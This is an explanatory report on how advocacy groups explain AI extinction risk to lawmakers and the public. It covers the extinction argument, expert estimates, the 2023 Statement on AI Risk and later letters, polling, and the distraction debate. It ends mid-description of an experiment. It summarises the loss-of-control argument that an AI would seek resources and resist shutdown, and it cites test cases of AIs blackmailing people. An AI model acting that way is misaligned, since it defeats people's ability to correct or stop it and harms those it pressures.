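# Explaining AI extinction risk to policymakers and the public

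## The claim, the organisations and their audiences

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills all humans. Computer scientists and philosophers debated it for decades, mostly among themselves. It became a regular subject for newspapers and legislatures in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then a handful of nonprofits have tried to explain the risk to lawmakers and the public, using one-sentence statements, books, long reports, imagined scenarios, private briefings and sponsored videos.

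The nonprofits fear that companies will build superintelligence and lose control of it, and that everyone will die as a result. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### The extinction argument

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most go through these steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed within years.
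2. Developers do not know how to make sure that such a system has the goals they intend. They do not write a modern AI system line by line. An automatic process adjusts the numbers in a very large network until the network performs well, and nobody can simply read its goals off the result.
3. Whatever goal the system ends up with, more resources would help it reach that goal, and so would staying switched on. It would therefore tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. (Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.)
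4. A system far more capable than people could out-plan them, and once they had lost control they could not win it back.
5. Most goals leave no place for humans, so the system would kill them, either to remove an obstacle or by using up what they need to live.

The argument does not require an AI to be malicious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), pointed out that humans are themselves made of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which broke down statements from people in the debate into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains roughly like this from 12 speakers. Another six chains, from four speakers, relied only on the claim that humans cannot control or bargain with something vastly smarter than they are, whatever it wants.

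Critics dispute different steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for instance, disputes the third, arguing that an agent will not necessarily seek power even though power might well improve its chance of reaching a given goal, because agents have many goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the outcome is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 14.4% over the next hundred years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), so a minority must have given very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists estimates by well-known individuals, ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI) through 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer and a Nobel laureate)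 to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5% in March 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five points to AI.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Some people who give a "p(doom)", the field's half-joking name for the probability of catastrophe, mean extinction, and others include any permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is often cited for his 10–25%, but he was speaking of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and he included harm from people and governments as well as from the AI itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be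 extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is the oldest of the nonprofits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence means better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI is also among the most pessimistic of the nonprofits. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* opens with the claim that extinction is the "default consequence" of superintelligence, and MIRI also says there that it would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years.

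The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research, trains researchers and advocates for safety standards. Outside the field it is best known for a one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of several AI companies signed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, works largely through open letters and advocacy for regulation. In a March 2023 letter, it asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go.

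ControlAI, which operates in Britain and the United States, briefs lawmakers, drafts bills and produces videos. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and organises protests for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The Seismic Foundation, in Washington, uses media marketing to reach decision-makers and their constituents.

Legal form partly affects what each organisation does. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), a charity whose lobbying is restricted by law, and it has said that this status limits its policy work.

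### Choices that every campaign faces

Campaigners must first decide how much of the argument to give. The Center for AI Safety offers a version in two sentences: many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance we will not be able to control what they do. This is easy to remember and repeat, but it stops at the fourth step of the argument and doesn't explain why an uncontrolled AI would kill anybody. A long text can explain this, though far fewer people will read it. MIRI's *The problem* (2025), for example, addresses the idea that if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want, a good outcome must be as likely as a bad one. It calls this a fallacy, since most possible goals would be very bad for humans.

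Organisations also have to choose between private briefings and public warnings. A lawmaker in a closed meeting can ask a basic question without embarrassment, and the person giving the briefing can adapt to the answer. But what the lawmaker says afterwards is constrained by what political strategists call the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can hold in public without serious political damage. A private conversation does little to widen that range unless somebody later speaks up. Public warnings can widen it directly, and MIRI credits those by Hinton and by Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, with doing so in 2023. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants for their p(doom). MIRI's chief executive, who was there, wrote that the institute would not have predicted such interest at the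 start of the year.

Campaigners also have to choose whether to open with extinction or with harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as job loss, bias or deepfakes. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 possible harms for likelihood and impact. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. Campaigners who open with jobs are therefore raising a harm that their audience probably considers more likely than extinction but less severe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of US adults were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents,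 the kind of danger that the extinction argument usually concerns.

The hardest choice may be how frank to be. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It holds that saying so openly is honest and also useful, because stating an idea candidly is how it enters the Overton window. ControlAI takes a similar approach with politicians, and its *2025 Impact report* describes informing lawmakers "without mincing words". The alternative is to ask for something the audience will readily accept, such as safety testing, and leave the rest for later.

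One MIRI staff member disagreed with the institute's emphasis on public argument and, in a note to its 2024 strategy, preferred technical evidence aimed at government science advisers and AI laboratories. A reader commenting on the same document worried that if MIRI kept telling people that alignment is very hard, and the field then appeared to make progress, the institute could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another commenter replied that forecasters who turn out to be wrong should lose some trust.

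### Two guides to talking about AI risk

The Center for AI Safety and ControlAI both publish advice for supporters who want to raise the subject with other people, and much of it is the same. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* both recommend listening first, using everyday words, pointing to things that have already happened, admitting uncertainty and leaving people with something to hope for.

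The Center for AI Safety gives more specific advice about language than ControlAI does. It suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". The real incidents it cites include deepfake frauds that fooled executives, AIs that blackmailed people, and ChatGPT encouraging a teenager towards suicide. The blackmail example needs some care, because the best-known cases come from Anthropic tests in which researchers invented a company and its employees, and a sceptical listener may well know that. ControlAI relies more on comparison. It suggests saying that engineers planned containment and cooling before they switched on a nuclear reactor, because nobody can add the basic safety features once it is running.

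The two organisations differ on scripts. The Center for AI Safety warns that nobody wants to hear one, and suggests that supporters tell the story of how they came to care about the subject. ControlAI supplies ready-made lines and a technique familiar from media training, in which the speaker acknowledges the other person's point, connects it to the core message, then delivers the information. Its model answer to a sceptic is that AI chief executives and developers are themselves raising concerns.

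That answer relies on the authority of people most of the audience distrusts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The quotation may still persuade, since people are more believable when they warn against their own product than when they praise it, but a listener could equally take it for advertising. ControlAI's list of quotations also includes Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, which, as he explained it, covers more than extinction.

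Neither organisation advises opening with extinction. ControlAI is blunt with lawmakers, but for conversations with friends and the public it suggests starting with what AI can do today, moving to problems people already worry about, and only then raising the long-term danger. The Center for AI Safety goes further and treats common worries as forms of the same concern. It suggests that fear of unemployment is often fear of losing control over one's life, and that concern about bias may be concern that AIs will not learn what we want them to learn. This gives supporters an easy way to raise the subject, but it can also lead them to tell people what they really meant, which is in tension with the advice to listen.

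A campaigner's "ask" is the specific action they request from a lawmaker or citizen. ControlAI advises supporters to bring concrete policy proposals and to end with a next step or a way to learn more. It recommends describing regulation as a limit on only "a sliver of AI", the dangerous part, that would leave useful products alone. The Center for AI Safety suggests writing to elected representatives to say that the issue could decide one's vote. Neither guide cites a test of whether these approaches work.

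### Belief, worry, salience and action

Whether a message works depends on whether it was meant to change belief, worry, salience or action. Belief is what a person thinks is true or likely, for instance that AI could end humanity. Worry is how much that prospect troubles them. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the problems they care about. Action is what they do about it, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or changing their vote.

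People can believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a priority, as The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows. The magazine polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The poll found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

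Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's impact in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to change this. If they are right, more information alone will not do much. ControlAI diagnoses the problem differently. When it published its results in March 2026, it wrote that most decision-makers and most of the public "are still in the dark" (ControlAI, 2026). That could be true of politicians while a quarter of the electorate has heard the message, accepts it and still votes on the cost of living. The Seismic Foundation draws this distinction between awareness and "cultural salience" when it describes its own work.

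Salience matters to lawmakers because voters could remove them from office over salient issues. In Punchbowl News' survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November midterms, while only 6% put AI or data centres there. The ranking can change, though. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but found that it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

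Of the four, belief is the easiest to shift in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk and discussion on AI extinction risk, open to the public, at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the danger from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject changed their views most. Afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but they were not asked to rank it against anything else, as respondents to The Argument's poll were.

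## One-sentence warnings: the 2023 statement on extinction and its successors

The sentence that 96% of the Harvard audience accepted was by then almost three years old. The Center for AI Safety had published it on 30 May 2023 as a signed statement, a short public text whose force comes largely from the people who sign it. The 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

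The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has a preamble of nearly 80 words that explains its purpose. The center wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers can all be worried but stay silent because each thinks the other ninety-nine would find the worry cranky. A public list of names can help them speak up by showing that others share the worry, even though it adds no new argument.

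David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who initiated the statement, later described this silence to Canadian MPs. He said extinction risk had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that even within AI, people believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when in fact many expressed such concerns in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The center also aimed to bring the risk further into the Overton window, according to its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

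### What a signer agrees to

Hendrycks kept the text short so that experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger or what to do about it could still sign it together. He told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also thought "people might object to small details" in a longer text.

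The statement's wording leaves signers a lot of room. They could support mitigating the risk by funding more safety research or by banning the technology. The statement calls this "a global priority" without specifying how many other priorities there are or who must act. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of publication that the statement did not specify which risks the signers had in mind, how severe they thought the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

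The statement gives no mechanism for extinction, and the right precautions depend on the mechanism. A signer might expect people to lose control of a superintelligence, or might expect a terrorist to use an obedient AI to make a pathogen. To explain how AI could endanger humanity, DW used separate comments by Yoshua Bengio, who described four routes. In his main one, a malicious person tells an AI to do something terrible. In the others, developers specify a goal badly, an AI adopts harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless goal, or competition between AIs favours the more selfish ones. WHYY, an American public radio station, instead opened *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* by telling readers that AI could soon be smarter and more powerful than people and that it was time to impose limits. Neither claim is in the statement, though many signers would have agreed with them.

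A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, because "risk" implies only that the chance is above zero. Someone who put the chance at 90% could sincerely sign, and so could someone who put it at 1%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than most estimates of the death toll of Covid-19.

Mentioning pandemics and nuclear war helps when warning about an unfamiliar danger, because governments already plan for both and nobody looks odd for worrying about them. The 2023 statement compares only how much priority the three risks deserve, but readers can easily take it to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or as likely to kill them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) encouraged the stronger reading with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".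 In the same release, Hendrycks argued that AI needs the same level of effort that the world has put into reducing nuclear risks, which is a much more definite position than the one he had asked people to sign.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people make an enormous effort to prevent it, signed the statement. He told Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the sentence sounds true both to people like him and to people who think the problem is more or less under control. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote. Krueger, who initiated the statement, told the Canadian MPs that superintelligence was perhaps five years away, and that one way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Yet Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was trying to build superintelligence,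 signed the statement too.

### The names

More than 350 people had signed by the first day, and the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The first signatories were a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached the main AI laboratories, where some employees signed it.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement. So did Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, several professors at Chinese universities and the singer Grimes. Neither Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, nor any other Meta leader signed, an absence the press release pointed out. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging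 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Such a list is some evidence for a reader who cannot judge the technical argument. It shows that people with relevant knowledge, and people who would lose money if governments restricted AI, were willing to sign a statement that the risk deserves attention. It does not show what share of experts agree, because nobody counted those who read the sentence and declined to sign. The press release described the signers as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, which a list of names cannot do.

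### Downing Street and the White House

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, retweeted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it came out (*PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023), so the subject wasn't new to him. In broadcast interviews he tried to reassure people who had read that AI might be as dangerous as a pandemic or a nuclear war. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* set these remarks beside what the government was doing. A policy paper from March had left AI to the existing regulators of each sector, and the Treasury had promised close to £1 billion for a supercomputer and a research programme. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, called the government's approach "keenly light touch".

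Sunak kept some distance from the claim. When asked at London Tech Week in June whether he believed in an existential risk, he started with jobs and misuse, then turned to risks "that some would call existential", attributing the belief to other people. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he was speaking alongside Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had signed the statement.

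By October, Sunak was quoting the statement almost word for word. In a speech ahead of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, he cited the leading experts who thought extinction risk should be a global priority, then added that people did not need to lose sleep over it for now. *Sunak says AI safety must be 'global priority'* reports that he also announced a government institute to test new AI models. This was about as much as the statement's organisers could have hoped for. It is unclear how much the statement contributed, since Sunak had been meeting AI executives before it appeared, and the institute was to examine all the risks of new models, not only extinction.

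The tone changed faster in Washington. In late March a Fox News reporter, Peter Doocy, quoted a MIRI researcher's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. At her briefing on 30 May, a reporter asked about a group of experts' extinction warning, which made the comparison to nuclear war and pandemics, and nobody seems to have laughed. She answered that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. According to Rev's transcript (2023), she also called the statement a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs", although Musk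 had signed the March letter asking for a pause, not this statement.

The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby spoke of "promise" and "peril", mentioned a recent meeting with technology executives and concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) contains the full exchange, in which Kirby did not mention extinction. On 1 June President Biden spoke about the dangers of AI to graduates of the Air Force Academy, and Fox News (2023) covered the speech, Kirby's answer and the statement together.

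The signatures probably explain part of the difference in reception. In March the White House press corps had heard one researcher's prediction that everybody would die, and in May it heard a milder claim signed by hundreds of people. But in between, Hinton had resigned from Google, Altman had told a Senate committee that AI could "go quite wrong", and the White House had invited the AI companies' chief executives to a meeting. None of the official answers committed the administration to anything new.

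### The marketing objection

Much of the press reaction concerned the signatories' motives. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement "might be more of the same hype". PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* used its headline to make the point that people who really believed the warning could stop building AI.

The more careful versions of the objection say that a warning could benefit AI companies in two ways, through advertising and through influence over the law. The advertising argument is that a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, and customers and investors want power. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that for somebody in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". On influence over the law, the writer Alex Kantrowitz noted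 that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then took part in the discussions when lawmakers wrote it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported both arguments, and added that the center had not immediately answered its question about funding.

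Meyer wrote that the statement's lack of detail was probably "a big draw" for chief executives, because it makes their technology sound powerful without requiring anything of them that would limit their future options. He also mentioned a separate objection, the most common one from academics, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

One reply is Hendrycks's account of the statement as a "coming-out" for executives who had held these views privately for some time and now found it easier to state them in public. The record supports this at least for Altman. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to sell, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Krueger's testimony also counts against the idea that the worry began as publicity. If researchers thought that mentioning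 extinction could end their careers, it would have been poor publicity within the field at the time.

Many of the signers had nothing to sell. Hinton had just left Google. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist whose own cause competes with AI for public attention, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. The marketing objection does not obviously apply to people like these. Even if it were right about every executive on the list, that would not show that the warning was false.

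It is stronger as an account of why the executives could sign so easily, since signing required little of them. In the same month, Altman had called for government licences for the most advanced models and had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, a threat he then partly took back. A person can sincerely fear a technology while hoping to profit from it and wanting to influence its rules. The organisers had also created a problem for themselves, as news reports led with the chief executives, the signers readers had most reason to distrust.

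### Longer texts and stronger demands

Since 2023, the Future of Life Institute has organised three public texts on AI that call for more than the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement does. The table compares all four.

| Text | Length | Demand | Signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | Laboratories pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000, including Musk and Bengio; few from the leading laboratories | No pause |
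| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | 22 words | Treat reducing extinction risk as a global priority | Over 350 on the first day, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Public replies from the British and US governments; Sunak later quoted it |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 100,000, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon; none of those three company heads | No prohibition |
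| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Five guidelines | Keep humans in control of AI, protect families, prevent concentration of power | Unions, religious bodies, campaigners of left and right; no AI companies, by design | A new coalition; 69–80% support for its principles in a poll |

The pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Each of these specific demands gave somebody a reason not to sign. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that an early draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Hendrycks would try to avoid small details of this sort two months later. Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Yudkowsky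 refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite halt.

Altman, Gates and Yudkowsky all signed the 22-word statement. Altman and Gates would hardly have accepted a letter strong enough for Yudkowsky, so the only text all three could sign was one that proposed no remedy. A specific demand loses both the people who think it goes too far and those who think it is too weak. This does not explain why Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, were missing from the statement on its first day, since anyone who wants to halt AI for six months could presumably agree that extinction is worth preventing.

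The number of signatures is a poor guide to any of this. The pause letter drew over 30,000 because the public could sign it, and some of the early names were false. One person who had signed it commented on the center's announcement that the extinction statement was better in one respect, because a shorter list of well-known people is quicker to verify and easier to take in. The organisers of the extinction statement needed particular people, above all the heads of the laboratories, who had not signed the pause letter.

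The letter did not win a pause either. Training went on, and a year later the Future of Life Institute itself noted that companies were investing vast sums in ever larger systems. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that the press secretary at first referred questions about a moratorium to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later. Supporters credit the letter with making governments treat AI as urgent, and it may well have prepared the ground for the May statement, though the two came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

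The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, was nearly as short as the 22-word statement but included a demand. Signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The introduction mentioned extinction last, after people's economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control, so someone could support the ban without giving extinction much thought. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signers included Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

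Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but they did not sign the later call to ban the kind of system most likely to cause it. They might have respectable reasons, such as thinking a ban unenforceable or expecting less careful companies and countries to ignore it. But their absence is what we would expect if Meyer's explanation of the 2023 signatures is right, and it limits what campaigners can infer from those signatures about the policies these companies would accept.

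Even this demand left some things open, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence or for "broad scientific consensus". People who want a permanent ban could sign it expecting scientists never to agree, alongside people who want only a delay and expect agreement soon. A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had left even more open. It urged governments to prohibit unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI but left them to define which those were, offering examples such as designing bioweapons without settling on a list. The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations, and it opened with 200 prominent signatories, ten of them Nobel laureates.

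The Pro-Human AI Declaration looks at first like an exception to the trade-off. Its five guidelines contain more to object to than any single sentence, yet its signers may be the most politically mixed of the four groups. AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026) traces the declaration to a January 2026 meeting of about 90 political, religious and community leaders in a New Orleans hotel, so secret that they learned who else was coming only when they entered the room. The signers include the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the businessman Richard Branson, who had all backed the 2025 statement, also signed.

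The breadth came partly from the institute's decision to invite nobody from the industry at the level of Altman, Musk and Hassabis, whom its Asilomar principles for beneficial AI had attracted in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because companies tend to dominate such meetings with their size and money. Without the companies present, participants could more easily agree on demands that would have cost them money. Every position in the declaration had the approval of at least 94% of those present. They agreed, for example, that companies must not exploit children's emotional attachments for profit, and that AI should not have legal personhood.

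A longer list of demands can therefore widen a coalition when the organisers choose items that the invited groups already want. A teachers' union can sign for the sake of schools and a church for the sake of families. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped to draft the declaration, thought that unions, religious groups and allies from both parties could together press lawmakers harder than her union could alone. But extinction becomes less prominent in such a list. The declaration's main themes are the concentration of power, the welfare of children and communities, and human agency and liberty. The institute has promoted it with an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", but by late 2026 its effect on legislation was not yet clear.

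Supporters of the 2023 statement differ about how much it achieved. One signer later wrote under the center's announcement that it was the most important statement on AI risk so far. He said he showed its text and a selection of the names in nearly all his talks to businesses, charities and government officials. Krueger called it "a watershed moment". But he told the Canadian MPs that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk, and that AI companies had meanwhile become powerful enough to make regulation harder.

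### Putting the sentence to the public

Because the statement is one sentence long, pollsters can use it verbatim. YouGov put it to 1,001 US voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter regulation of AI, and 70% agreed. In a 2024 Harvard Undergraduate Association survey of 273 undergraduates, about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares both results with those from the event's audience, 93% of whom agreed before the talk began.

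Agreement ranged from 40% to 93% even though the wording was the same each time, so the differences must come from who was answering, when, and in what setting. The book-talk audience had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains much of the 93%. Nobody has explained why the students agreed so much less often than voters in general had the year before. They may have thought the risk smaller, or they may have taken "global priority" more literally. Because the surveys come from different years and populations, they can't show whether the public as a whole grew more or less concerned.

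Agreement with the sentence is also weak evidence of concern in any one survey, because respondents can agree without giving up another priority, accepting a tax or a slower economy, or doing anything afterwards. When voters in The Argument's poll had to choose among issues, few picked AI. Survey researchers have also long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, particularly on subjects they have not thought about. This sentence is especially easy to agree with, because people may feel that rejecting it would mean saying they are unconcerned about human extinction. The mention of pandemics probably also increased agreement in a poll taken soon after Covid-19.

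The Harvard figures show that agreement with the sentence is only loosely related to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Before the talk, 57% of the audience put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 40% or higher, and 43% put it lower. Only 7% did not agree with the sentence, so at least 36% thought the danger less likely than 40% but still wanted it to be a global priority. These views are consistent, since even a small chance of extinction may well deserve priority. But a campaigner who knows only that somebody agrees cannot tell whether that person expects a catastrophe or just thinks precautions are prudent.

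The Future of Life Institute's poll on its declaration has much the same weakness. The institute ran the survey with Tavern Research in February 2026. Support ranged from 69%, for the principle that AI must not create monopolies or concentrate control, to 80%, for the principle that humans must stay in control of AI and keep it from harming children, families and communities. Javorsky took this as proof that the declaration "is actually resonating" with ordinary people. The results do suggest that few voters object to the principles. But the most popular one, as AIChief reports it, combines human control with child safety, so a parent who worries only about chatbots could support it without thinking about superintelligence.

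The 2023 sentence is a crude tool even for measuring the effect of a message. In the Harvard audience, 93% agreed with it at the start, so the talk could hardly have added much, and the rise to 96% amounts to two or three people out of 89. The share who agreed strongly had more room to rise and went from 73% to 85%.

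## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Many academics objected to the 2023 statement because they thought that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The leading scientific journal *Nature* took this view in an editorial that June, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors dismissing the warnings as "fearmongering narratives" and likening them to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they also complained that doomsday talk pushes countries to race each other and lets a narrow group of executives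 and technologists dominate the discussion.

Critics were still making this objection three years later. In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls for a slowdown in AI development. In response, Lennard (2026) made what may be the strongest version of the objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept. Whatever the executives believe, she wrote, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the harms that people already know about. She also found the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. Because a sincere warning can distract people as much as a cynical one, evidence that the executives mean what they say doesn't answer her argument.

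Other commentators made similar complaints that autumn. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained that doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). Much of the criticism came from the political left, but the left was divided. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

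People who make this objection may mean different things. They may think that talk of extinction makes individuals worry less about bias or job loss, that it leads regulators, funders and journalists to spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem, or that it benefits AI companies through hype or lighter rules. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the best experimental evidence concerns the first.

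### What individuals worry about

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

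Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". The researchers later thought this question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its importance, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

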